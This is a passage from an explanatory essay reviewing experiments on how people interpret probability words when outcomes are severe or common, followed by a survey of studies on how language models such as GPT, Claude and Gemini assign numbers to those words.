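Another solution is to find two illnesses that really are equally common. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), chose deafness and insomnia, which each had an incidence of about 4% in France in 2000. They asked 810 people to imagine that their family doctor had said they would "possibly" develop each condition within the year. Participants then rated whether the doctor was thinking of a 10% chance, a 20% chance, and so on up to 100%. The ratings formed a curve for each person and condition, and Bonnefon and Villejoubert compared the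 peaks.

The average peak was 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia, a difference of about 8 points (95% confidence interval: 6 to 9 points). This estimate is precise by the standards of the field because the sample was large and every participant judged both conditions.

People may not think the two conditions are equally common, even though their incidence is equal. Most people probably know more bad sleepers than deaf people and would guess that insomnia is more common. That would lower the reading for deafness, so the true severity effect could be larger than 8 points.

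Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people (about one in seven of those who had answered the questions) who thought insomnia would be worse news than deafness. This makes sense in an experiment on how bad an outcome seems to the reader. But a doctor or a newspaper can't exclude such readers, and the average effect across everyone would presumably be smaller.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert call these curves membership functions, the standard term for usage functions, but they asked participants to judge what the doctor thought rather than how well "possibly" fits each probability. The 8-point difference is therefore in the estimate participants attributed to the doctor. As with the islands, this doesn't show whether the word itself means something different for deafness.

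### Beyond medicine and beyond words

Villejoubert, Almond and Alison (2009), in *Interpreting claims in offender profiles*, also found the severity effect in police work, where the offender's perceived dangerousness takes the place of an illness's severity. An offender profile is an adviser's description of an unknown criminal, inferred from the crime.

Good outcomes may have a similar effect. Weber describes a 1991 experiment by Cohen and Wallsten in which people gave probability words higher numbers when the outcome was more desirable. If that is right, "severity effect" is too narrow a name, because higher stakes in either direction may raise the numbers. A very pleasant outcome would also be a poor neutral comparison for a very unpleasant one, since both might raise the numbers.

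The severity effect also occurs when the probability is given as a number. In *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) report two preregistered experiments with 1,318 participants in total. (Preregistered means the researchers committed to their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.) They told participants the chance of catching a disease as a ratio, and varied whether the disease was more severe, like Ebola, or less severe, like Lyme disease. Participants judged severe outcomes more likely than less severe ones at the same stated probability. The researchers also varied the form of the ratio, because people tend to think "1 in 100" is more probable than "10 in 1,000", though the two are equal. The form had its own effect, which was about the same size for both levels of severity, so participants gave the highest judgements for a severe outcome with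 a "1 in" ratio.

This result makes all the others harder to interpret. A reader who sees "1 in 10" has no vague word to interpret, so severity must also influence how probable something seems after the reader knows the number. Some of the severity effect for "unlikely" or "possibly" may therefore have little to do with language. An experimenter could estimate how much by describing the same mild and severe outcomes to two groups, using the word for one group and the number people usually attach to it for the other. Only the extra shift in the first group would come from interpreting the word.

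### Do speakers choose stronger words for worse outcomes?

Patt and Schrag tested students who were pretending to be forecasters. Psychologists in Britain later worked with the weather services of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to test 363 weather professionals, 150 in a pilot and 213 in the main experiment. Each scenario described an effect of heavy rain or flooding and gave its probability as a range, such as 20–40%. The participants issued a warning by clicking a cell in a World Meteorological Organization grid, whose rows are levels of likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and whose columns are levels of severity.

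The grid makes this a tough test because participants could signal danger by choosing a more severe column, without changing the likelihood row. Someone who can choose only a probability word may pick a stronger one because they have no other way to signal danger.

Many of them raised the likelihood anyway. In the main experiment, warnings for severe effects had higher likelihood ratings than warnings for minor effects with the same stated probabilities, and partial eta squared was 0.17. But the results varied between countries in a puzzling way:

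| | Pilot | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No clear effect | Effect |
| Philippines | Effect | No clear effect |
| Vietnam | Not tested | Effect |
| Malaysia | Not tested | No clear effect |

The pilot found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia, and the main experiment found the reverse. The psychologists tentatively suggested that the effect was missing in Malaysia and the Philippines because participants there read the materials in English, which wasn't their first language. This doesn't fit the pilot, where Filipino participants showed the effect despite also reading English. A better explanation for the Philippines may be that the recruitment email for the main experiment mistakenly revealed the research questions. That wouldn't explain why the effect was missing in Malaysia or in the Indonesian pilot.

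In all four countries, participants who saw an effect as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. This pattern is more consistent but less convincing, because someone who finds a scenario alarming may give higher ratings on both scales.

The severity of an earlier forecast could also influence a later one. In some scenarios, participants issued one warning three days ahead and another one day ahead. The second warning was always for a highly probable effect of middling severity, while the first was for either a severe or a minor effect. In Indonesia and Vietnam, participants gave the second warning a higher likelihood if the first had been for a severe effect.

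When the psychologists asked these professionals directly how they would warn of a severe effect with a low likelihood, only between 17% and 32% in each country chose the option that raised the likelihood row. Their accounts of their own habits didn't correlate with what they had done in the task.

Severe weather is rarer than minor weather, so rarity could explain the professionals' choice of likelihood rows, just as it could explain the students' choice of words. A 40% chance may deserve a "high" rating for something that usually has a 20% chance. But the professionals also did the reverse task and turned finished warnings into percentages. Within the same likelihood row, they gave higher percentages to warnings of severe effects (partial eta squared = 0.35), although rarity should have made those percentages lower. The Filipino participants again showed no clear effect, and the Malaysians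 showed one only for medium and high likelihoods.

If people know that forecasters exaggerate dangers and correct for it, as Patt and Schrag's theory holds, forecasters should correct the most on this reverse task. But these professionals, who had raised the likelihood when they wrote warnings, raised the percentage again when they read them.

The pattern may be different in private conversation. A doctor who has to tell a patient about a probable cancer may choose a weaker word to soften the news. Andreadis and colleagues mention an experiment by Juanchich and Sirota in which polite speakers generally communicated lower risks than less polite ones. So a strong word for a grave outcome does not necessarily exaggerate the risk. A public warning could overstate the speaker's estimate, while a doctor giving bad news could understate it.

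### What happens when a warning is passed on

If speakers and listeners both shift probabilities upwards for severe outcomes, the estimated risk grows as people pass it on. Suppose a forecaster thinks a flood has a 10% chance and, because it would be a disaster, chooses a word she would ordinarily use for 14%. For the same reason, her listener takes the word to mean 18% instead of the usual 14%. If the listener tells a neighbour, who tells someone else, and the same shifts occur each time, the neighbour will think the chance is 26% and the next person will think it is 34%. The shifts would have to get smaller as the estimates approached 100%.

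Under Patt and Schrag's theory, the forecaster adds four points and the listener subtracts four, so both end up with 10%. If the listener added points instead, their estimate would be higher than the forecaster's.

Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, tested this directly in four experiments by passing a probability through five to seven groups of people. At each stage, participants took an answer from someone in the previous group and turned it from a word into a number or from a number into a word. The probabilities rose along the chain, as expected from two upward shifts.

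The numbers also rose for events that weren't severe, and for good events, so severity can't be the main reason for the growth. Harris and colleagues think that communicating a probability draws attention to the possibility of the event, and that people then judge it more probable. Because of this, a rise in a chain about a severe event is very weak evidence for a severity effect unless it is compared with the rise in a matching chain about a mild event.

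### How large the effect is, and how general

The controlled experiments support a modest upward shift in the numbers readers give for worse outcomes. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's 8-point difference is 0.23 standard deviations, about half the effect in Harris and Corner's weakest experiment. The choice of outcomes may explain the gap. Bonnefon and Villejoubert compared deafness with insomnia, which is less severe but still bad, while Harris and Corner compared a rise in sea level that destroys an island with one that does little harm.

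Individual differences are much larger than either effect, so knowing how bad an outcome is helps us predict the average reader's interpretation but helps very little with a particular reader's. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment, the standard deviation of the peaks was over 30 points for each illness. If we pick one reader's number for "possible deafness" and a different reader's number for "possible insomnia", the number for deafness will be higher only about 56% of the time, assuming both sets of numbers follow a bell curve. For the larger of Harris and Corner's effects, the equivalent figure is about two-thirds.

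The sizes of the base-rate and severity effects can't be compared directly, although the base-rate effect looks somewhat larger. Wallsten and colleagues found a shift of a little over 11 points, averaged over nine words, compared with 8 points for "possibly" here. Each number depends on how far apart the experimenters set the base rates or the severities, and there is no obvious way to say whether December and October snow differ more in frequency than deafness and insomnia do in severity. The words also differ. The base-rate effect is strongest for neutral and high words, while the controlled severity experiments used "possibly" and "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Severity could have a larger or smaller influence on "likely" or "very likely", which those experiments didn't test.

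A more useful comparison is between the effects as they occur together, since ordinary readers seldom meet a severe outcome that is as common as a mild one. Here the base rate often seems to win. It did for most of Weber and Hilton's participants. The same pattern appears in the averages that Andreadis and colleagues calculated from studies of health risks, with three studies behind each number:

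| Word | Mild outcome | Severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| Common | 50.5% | 43.1% |

Readers gave both words lower numbers for the severe outcome. For "rare", the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance, while for "common" they barely touch. These averages don't account for how common readers thought the outcomes were, so they aren't evidence against the severity effect. But they suggest that someone who knows only that an outcome is severe, and therefore expects readers to choose a higher number, will often be adjusting in the wrong direction.

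## Why severity changes the reading, and whether the change is a mistake

A reader who takes "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia isn't necessarily making a mistake. Doctors may have a higher probability in mind when they use the word for deafness. Or the reader may be raising the estimate out of caution or fear. These explanations predict different experimental results, and whether the higher number is a good one to act on depends on which explanation is right.

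### Bad news and tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the severity effect to politeness. People use probability words to soften unwelcome statements as well as to express uncertainty. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" may have little doubt that you are. In one sample of American English that they cite, 39% of probability terms served to protect someone's feelings or dignity.

A patient who hears that they will "possibly" go deaf can therefore think that the doctor is unsure, or that the doctor is fairly sure and is breaking the news gently. If the doctor is being gentle, the probability is high, in the extreme case nearly certain. Worse news gives the doctor more reason to be gentle, so more patients should interpret the word this way, which raises the average number. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, had already found that people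 gave "possibly" and "probably" higher numbers in criticisms and impositions than in harmless statements.

In their 2006 experiment, they tested the idea by asking participants, who had already rated what the doctor meant by "possibly", whether he had used the word because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to announce the news tactfully. For deafness, 60% chose tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. The table shows the average peaks of the participants' curves.

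| How participants took the word | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| As uncertainty | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| As tact | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

In each of the first two rows, the averages for the two illnesses hardly differ. The gap in the bottom row arises because many more people took "possible" as tact for deafness than for insomnia. If only 17% had taken "possible deafness" that way, its average would have been about 58%, and there would have been no severity effect. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was expressing uncertainty about both illnesses, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

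This result doesn't prove that tact causes the higher numbers. Participants answered the question about tact last, so someone who had given deafness a high number out of worry might then have picked tact because it fitted that answer. Later experiments found the same link when the question about the speaker's intention came first, which makes this less likely. The 295 people were also possibly those who pay little attention to severity.

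Politeness explains Harris and Corner's island result less well. Readers gave a forecast that the sea may rise a higher number when the rise would destroy the island, though such a forecast isn't personal news that somebody has to break gently. Patt and Schrag assumed that the public expects forecasters to play up catastrophes, which counts against the reply that officials play them down to prevent panic. Politeness can explain at most part of the severity effect, probably a larger part in a doctor's office than in a climate report.

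### Do speakers soften as much as listeners think?

Whether the patient's adjustment is a mistake depends on what speakers do. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to imagine they thought a friend's used car had a 50% chance of breaking down and a friend's stocks had a 50% chance of losing value. For each risk, participants picked one of seven phrases to tell the friend, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and said why they chose it.

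In about 42% of cases, speakers said they had been trying to be tactful, or cautious in case they were wrong. Of the tactful speakers, 51% chose a phrase below the middle of the scale for the car, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to communicate the probability. Speakers were again asked about their motives last. But Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, told speakers in advance what to aim for, and those told to be polite still communicated lower risks.

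So speakers do soften bad news. It's less clear that listeners should add much to compensate. Sirota and Juanchich's participants also gave the number that each phrase meant to them, which lets us compare their messages with the 50% they were supposed to convey:

| Speaker's stated aim | Stocks | Car |
|---|---|---|
| To communicate the probability | 59% | 56% |
| To be tactful | 52% | 44% |
| To be cautious | 46% | 48% |

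The tactful speakers conveyed lower probabilities than the informative speakers, who had exaggerated. The tactful speakers were closer to the truth about the stocks and no further from it about the car. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment, people who took "possibly" as tact put its probability 14 to 19 points higher than people who took it as uncertainty. If a friend had added that much to a tactful description of the stocks or the car, the friend's estimate would have been well above 50%.

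We can't conclude that patients overcorrect, because a doctor with a diagnosis may soften much more than someone discussing a friend's car. Cautious speakers don't always shift in the same direction either. Of the 24 in the car scenario, ten chose a phrase below the middle and ten chose one above it. A few participants wrote that they had deliberately exaggerated to be on the safe side.

However, the adjustment isn't an error if it is about the right size. Harris's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, points out that a listener who undoes a polite understatement does not have a distorted view of the event. Politeness changes how likely a speaker is to choose each word, since a doctor who is 75% sure is more willing to say "possibly" about deafness than about insomnia. In the Bayesian account of the base-rate effect, those chances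 stay the same and the reader's prior shifts instead.

A good guess would also allow for uncertainty about the doctor's motive. Suppose doctors who say "possibly" about deafness have 55% in mind when they are unsure and 74% when they are being tactful, and 60% of them are being tactful. The best estimate is then 0.6 × 74% + 0.4 × 55%, or about 66%. A patient who settles on one motive will guess too high or too low, even though the average guess over all patients is right.

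### When underestimating costs more

Weber's explanation rests on the consequences of misreading the phrase, not on the speaker's manners. Someone who underestimates a "slight chance" of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups and then feels relieved. If it's unclear what number a phrase stands for, guessing too high is the less harmful mistake.

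The same thing happens with prices. Weber describes experiments in which people judged the true value of a used car after seeing several valuations of it. Those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high valuations and those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low ones, so each group leaned away from the mistake that would cost it money.

We can work out how far a guess should move. Suppose the speaker's estimate is p and the reader guesses g. Each point by which the guess is too low costs a, and each point by which it is too high costs b. Raising g slightly saves a if p is above g and costs b if p is below it. Let F(g) be the probability that p is below g. The best guess is where the expected saving equals the expected cost:

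a × (1 − F(g)) = b × F(g)

F(g) = a / (a + b)

The best guess is the a/(a + b) quantile of the plausible range, the point with that share of the probability below it. A reader might take "unlikely" to mean anything from 0 to 33%, with all values equally plausible. If underestimates and overestimates are equally bad, the best guess is then the midpoint, about 16%. If underestimates are three times as bad as overestimates of the same size, it is three-quarters of the way up the range, about 25%.

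Underestimates need to be only about twice as bad as overestimates to produce an 8-point shift, the size of the effect found in experiments. This assumes an evenly spread range of 50 points, and people's ranges for "possible" are typically wider than that.

The formula also predicts that vaguer words should shift more. With a cost ratio of three to one, the shift is a quarter of the width of the range, which is 12.5 points for a 50-point range but only 2.5 points for "almost certain", whose range is about 10 points wide. An exact number should not shift at all. That makes Clelland and Haigh's result awkward, because their participants judged severe diseases more likely even when the stated chance was "1 in 10". Weber's account can cope only if readers doubted the stated number. (The politeness account has a similar way out. Sirota and Juanchich mention experiments in which listeners who thought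 a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted numbers upwards too.)

### Poisoned apples and falling bombs

A wrong estimate does harm only if someone acts on it, so Weber's account predicts that severity won't affect estimates when nobody can do anything about the outcome. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested this without using probability words. Participants saw a plan of an orchard with over 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, and estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she picked one at random. The bad apples were fatally poisonous in one version and sour in the other. Both versions used the same plans, and counting the trees would have taken too long.

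Estimates were higher for poisonous apples than for sour ones in three experiments, which included 73, 100 and 227 people after exclusions. The effects were small (partial eta squared of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02). In the first two experiments, when under 5% of the trees were bad, people put the chance of a sour apple at about 13%, which was already too high, and the chance of a poisonous one even higher. People taking more care over a serious question can't explain this, because more care should have made their estimates more accurate.

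Harris's thesis also includes two experiments about a bomber running out of fuel. The bomb will land at random within a circle on a map, either in a river, where it won't explode, or on land. The land is a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. Severity made no clear difference in either experiment, and Harris suggests this is because nobody in the story can use the estimate to change anything.

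The null results are weak evidence on their own. The larger of the two experiments had 110 participants, and a sample that size would detect an effect as small as the one in the largest orchard experiment only about a third of the time. So Harris and colleagues also varied control directly. In one experiment, all the bad apples were poisonous. Some participants read that the farmer wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, while others read that he could do nothing more to protect his daughter. The first group gave higher estimates, except when almost all the trees were bad.

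A final experiment varied both control and severity. Debris from military training flights might fall on a town or on wasteland, and the air force either wanted an estimate to help it choose a site or had no other site available. Estimates were higher for the town than for the wasteland only when the air force still had a choice. However, the direct test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant. A test of the exact predicted pattern was significant, but it compared the group with both a choice and a town against the other three, and that group could also stand out if control and severity each raised estimates separately.

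Experiments by De Moliere (2015), in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, provide some independent support. Only people who felt powerful gave higher probabilities to negative events. De Moliere also varied how controllable the events were, and concluded that people who feel powerful respond this way because they feel able to act.

Harris uses control to explain why Weber and Hilton found a severity effect for only some of their medical scenarios. The numbers participants gave reliably rose with severity in four scenarios, including one about whether to have a flu shot. They didn't reliably rise in a set where a doctor at an annual check-up only predicts an illness. This pattern is reasonable, but Weber's own example, a slight chance of skin cancer, isn't one of the four, and she explains it by the patient's decision about monitoring. Almost any diagnosis gives a patient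 something to decide, so the account can fit nearly any result unless researchers say in advance which scenarios involve control.

### Vividness and arousal

Weber and Hilton originally gave a simpler explanation, which they called a "worry effect". They suggested, as quoted by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, that severe events may draw attention to higher probabilities. On this account, the reader pictures the disaster, which makes it seem more probable.

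In Weber's later account, which also relies on imagination, a reader starts from the word's usual number and mentally tries out others, trying more high numbers than low ones for fear of underestimating. The two ideas predict different estimates when an outcome is horrifying but nobody can prevent it, because vividness should still raise the estimate but the unequal harm from underestimating and overestimating should not.

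The evidence on control therefore suggests that vividness is not the whole explanation. A bomb that kills everyone in a city is surely vivid, and a poisoned child is equally horrifying whether or not her father can build a fence. Harris adds that people tend to feel more fear when they have less control, so fear should have produced the opposite result. But the fence experiment changed more than control, because participants in one group were advising a worried father, which may have made the danger feel more immediate.

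Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a more specific mechanism, in which having a stake in an outcome makes people physically aroused and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. The effect should occur with good outcomes as well as bad ones, and Vosgerau reported both in four studies, one of them with soccer fans. If correct, this mechanism would explain why Cohen and Wallsten found higher numbers for desirable outcomes too.

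De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce these results, as they reported in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, and their Bayesian meta-analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. De Molière's thesis also looked for evidence of the proposed mechanism, that people misread their own arousal. If they do, the effect should depend on how well they sense what is happening in their bodies. It did when people rated this ability themselves, but not when de Molière measured it objectively. Measurements of arousal from the skin's electrical response didn't support the mechanism either.

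If vividness or arousal does raise the number, the rise is an error, because how upset a reader feels is not evidence of what the doctor thinks. The size of the rise would also depend on how good the reader's imagination is.

### Counting severity twice

A good decision already takes the size of the loss into account, so Harris and Weber are only partly right about the shift due to unequal losses. Harris describes it as a rational reaction to uncertainty, and Weber presents it as a response to people's circumstances rather than a cognitive error.

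Harris's thesis gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet has a value of −100 and carrying the umbrella a value of −10. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of −30, so taking it is better. In general, a precaution with a value of −10 that prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 10%.

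That threshold is low because one mistake is worse than the other. Taking a needless precaution wastes 10, while skipping a necessary one loses 90 more than taking it would have. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, so the 10% threshold already accounts for severity.

Suppose a doctor uses a word to mean an 8% chance of the loss, and the patient reads it as 14% because the loss would be terrible. The expected loss is 8, so the precaution isn't worth its cost of 10. But the patient thinks the expected loss is 14 and pays for the precaution. The patient has counted severity twice, once in the probability and once in the size of the loss.

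The quantile formula doesn't justify the patient's reading. Suppose the word could mean anything from 0 to 16%, with all values equally plausible. If underestimates are penalized seven times as heavily as overestimates, the formula gives 14%. That is the best answer for someone who must name one number and is penalized according to how far off it is. But the patient's expected loss is proportional to the probability, so the right number to multiply by the loss is the average of the range, which is still 8%.

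Reading a probability word as a higher number when the outcome is severe can make sense if nobody will take the severity into account later. Someone who takes precautions against any risk above 20%, whatever the stakes, would do better to inflate the probabilities of disasters than to treat them like minor problems. But inflating them is a crude substitute for lowering the threshold, and it makes the numbers unsafe to pass on, because someone who does take severity into account can't tell how much was added.

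People could avoid the problem by hedging only in what they say and keeping an honest estimate for their own decisions, but they may not be able to keep the two separate. Harris describes an experiment by Bottom and Paese in which buyers and sellers bargained over a used truck and estimated each other's limit. The estimates were over-optimistic, even though the other side never saw them. When participants learned the real limits at the end, some stuck to their estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying. If hedged probabilities turn into beliefs in the same way, people will count severity twice in their own decisions.

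Fear may even lead people to factor in severity a third time. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people facing a frightening risk often exaggerate how much a precaution would help.

On the politeness account, the same patient could be right. If the doctor thinks the chance is 14% but tactfully chooses a word that normally means 8%, then 14% is the correct reading and the precaution is worth taking. The patient uses severity in judging the probability only as evidence about how the doctor speaks, and so doesn't count it twice. We can't tell from the patient's answer alone which account applies, so an experimenter would have to compare patients' readings with the estimates of the doctors who chose the words.

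Until someone does that, the most reasonable view is that the upward shift partly reflects real information about the likelihood when one person is breaking bad news to another, though patients may shift too far. The case for this is much weaker for a public warning, where few readers have reason to expect tact. The weather professionals in Southeast Asia also tended to raise the likelihood for severe effects, so a reader correcting for the speaker's habits should adjust downwards. An upward shift is then a hedge or an error, and a reader who will weigh the loss anyway should leave it out.

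## What language models do with probability words

Researchers have tested language models on probability words in three ways. They ask what number a word stands for on its own, what number a speaker means by it in a sentence, or which word best describes a given probability. A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. It may give "unlikely" the same number as people do when the word stands alone, but a very different number from theirs when the word appears in a sentence about a stroke. Neither answer would show which word the model would write for a 20% chance of a stroke.

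### Reading a word on its own

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They included GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude 4.5 models and several small open models, such as Llama 3 8B. The prompt gave each expression on its own, not in a sentence, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression. The paper compared their answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz collected in 1990.

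On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. Part of the 14-point gap may come from the choice of human benchmark, since Andreadis and colleagues' pooled mean from health studies is 43%.

The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people did, which shows when you add up the averages for pairs of opposites. If "unlikely" is as far below 50% as "likely" is above it, their averages add up to 100.

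| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 96 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 96 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91 |

The models' values for opposite probability words are more symmetric than people's. Their values for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 11 points more than people's do, or five to six points more per word. This gap is small compared with the differences between individual people.

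Petridis and colleagues found that language models gave both positive and negative probability words higher values than people did on average. Their abstract highlights the bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but their tests give little support for singling these words out. The models' estimates exceeded the human averages by only 2.1 points more for negative words than for positive ones (p = 0.05). The median difference was 0.9 points, and there was no significant difference when the models also had to explain their answers. The researchers call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established".

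They also checked whether each model interprets probability words the same way it uses them. Each model chose a word for a given number, then turned that word back into a number in a separate query. The average gap between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four small models it was more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

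Some of this error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of words. If a model's final answers take k different values, its average error can't be expected to fall below 25/k. GPT-5.4 used nine values, so its minimum was 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0. The large models are therefore fairly consistent when there is no context, which is necessary for keeping the meanings of their words fixed.

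Older models matched people less well. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 probability words, which the models read in short contexts. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the words, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median.

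Kejriwal (Fortune, 2026) suggests that models may be averaging over conflicting uses of probability words in their training data. Nobody has tested this directly, but drug side effects would be a good test case because regulators and laypeople use "common" so differently.

### Reading a word in a medical question

Jackson and colleagues wrote questions that a patient might ask about ten probability words, and varied how severe the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded. In March 2025 they put 800 of these questions to each of four chatbots: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

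The chatbots often explained the word without giving a number. GPT-4o and Gemini left the number out about 93% of the time, Grok 76% and Claude 31%. Severe conditions made this more common, with an odds ratio of 3.25. At that ratio, a chatbot that leaves out the number in half of its answers about mild conditions would leave it out in about 76% of its answers about severe ones. Anxious wording had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 4.63.

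Patients with the most serious conditions were therefore the least likely to get a number. They had to interpret the probability word themselves, and people tend to give the same word a higher number when the condition is serious.

The researchers then changed the instructions to require a single probability from the chatbots. In 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the number changed significantly with severity or anxious wording. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, so the chatbots' readings clearly do depend on context.

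But Jackson and colleagues don't report in the article whether the numbers went up or down, or how many changed because of severity alone, so we can't tell whether the chatbots showed a severity effect like people's. The number of significant changes also doesn't show how large the changes were. Some chatbots gave the same number every time they saw a calm question about a mild condition. Gemini, for example, always gave 20% for "unlikely". When answers vary this little, even a shift of a point or two can be statistically significant.

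Even a clear direction would be hard to interpret unless the severe and mild conditions were equally common.

For mild conditions and calm questions, the article does give the numbers. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to laypeople's readings than to the European Commission's bands for side effects. This is true of some chatbots more than others:

| Source of the number | Rare | Common |
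|---|---|---|
| European Commission band | 0.01–0.1% | 1–10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 1.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6.0% | 65.5% |
| Laypeople (pooled mean) | 10.0% | 58.7% |

Claude's number for "common" is much closer to the official band than to the lay average, while Gemini's is above the lay average. Most of the other numbers lie between the band and the lay average, possibly because the chatbots learned from both drug leaflets and everyday writing. If a patient reads on a leaflet that nausea is "common" and asks GPT-4o what this means, it could answer 38.5%, almost four times the top of the official band.

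"Possible" also varied a lot, from 14% for Grok to 56% for Gemini. The average was 30%, well below the lay mean of 43%, whereas the models Petridis and colleagues tested put the word on its own well above the human average. Most of the models differ between the two experiments, so we can't conclude that medical questions lower the number. But the high estimates for "possible" on its own may not carry over to sentences.

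### When the model thinks the statement is false

The clearest evidence about the direction of a shift comes from statements that are true or false. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested ten models between April and June 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. In a typical test, the model reads that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, then estimates the probability from Maria's perspective. Nobody can check a claim like this, so the reader has little information except the probability word. On such claims, seven of the ten models agreed with people's answers better than the average individual did.

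The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half true and half false, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mars". The question was still about the speaker's estimate, so whether the statement was true shouldn't have mattered much. But the six best models gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower when the statement was false. People showed a much smaller difference.

The gap was 49.5 points for "possible". If this is an average over the same six models, "possible" alone contributes 3.5 points to the overall average of 7.0 across the 14 expressions, and the other 13 average about 3.7 points. It makes sense that "possible" would shift most, because it fits such a wide range of probabilities that it gives readers little reason to change their prior estimate.

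The result also held for 400 school science statements. Nine of the ten models gave lower numbers for the false ones, by 6 to 17 points.

A model's belief about a statement (measured by asking whether it is true) resembles a base rate. The model has both before it reads the probability word, and both can shift the number it assigns to that word. In the Bayesian account of the base-rate effect, though, the prior describes what the speaker's estimate is likely to be. It should include the base rate, because speakers usually know roughly how common an event is, but it should include the model's own knowledge only if the speaker is likely to share it.

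Suppose a doctor writes that cancer is "unlikely" and then orders a biopsy, which comes back positive. A model is given the doctor's note and the biopsy report, and must estimate what probability the doctor had in mind. The rate of cancer among such patients is useful evidence because the doctor presumably knew it, but the biopsy result is not, because the doctor hadn't seen it. A model that interprets "unlikely" as 90% after processing the biopsy report has given its own estimate of the chance of cancer instead of the doctor's.

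General knowledge could justify a small gap between the numbers for true and false statements. Most people know it's false that Mars is the nearest planet to the sun, so someone who calls that "possible" may well have a low estimate. But the people in the experiment had the same reason to lower their numbers and did so much less, so Belem and colleagues are probably right that the models failed to separate their own uncertainty from the speaker's.

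This result therefore isn't evidence that models show the base-rate effect. A model could be very sensitive to whether a statement is true without being sensitive to how common an event is. No one seems to have repeated the test on newer models. Petridis and colleagues covered several newer generations but deliberately left out the speaker and the statement.

### The model's own estimates

A model that adjusts a word for the base rate also needs a reasonable idea of that rate. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability, using statements without probability words. They split 105 items from an existing test of commonsense reasoning into 210 pairs of statements. In one pair, the first statement was that a drought occurred in a region and the second was that the crops perished. Between 25 and 30 people judged how likely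 the second statement in each pair was, given the first. Eight models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each pair 30 times.

The models mostly agreed with people about outcomes that were very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave numbers near the middle of the scale, even where people's median was there, although GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others did. Their answers to the same question almost always varied less than people's did.

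If models expect more extreme base rates than people do, base rates could shift their readings of probability words more than they shift people's. Suppose a reader gives the word two-thirds of the weight and the base rate one-third. If people put the base rates of two events at 30% and 60%, their readings of the same word will differ by 10 points. With the same weights, a model that puts the base rates at 10% and 85% will give readings that differ by 25 points. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

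Something similar could happen with severity if models' estimates depend on whether an outcome is good or bad, and Cho and Koshiyama (2026) report in *OptimismBench* that the estimates do. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 scenarios, such as passing or not passing an exam. They classify 14 as optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as pessimistic.

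Their score doesn't measure optimism, however. With S for the estimate of success and F for the estimate of failure, both in percent, it is

Skew = S − (100 − F) = S + F − 100

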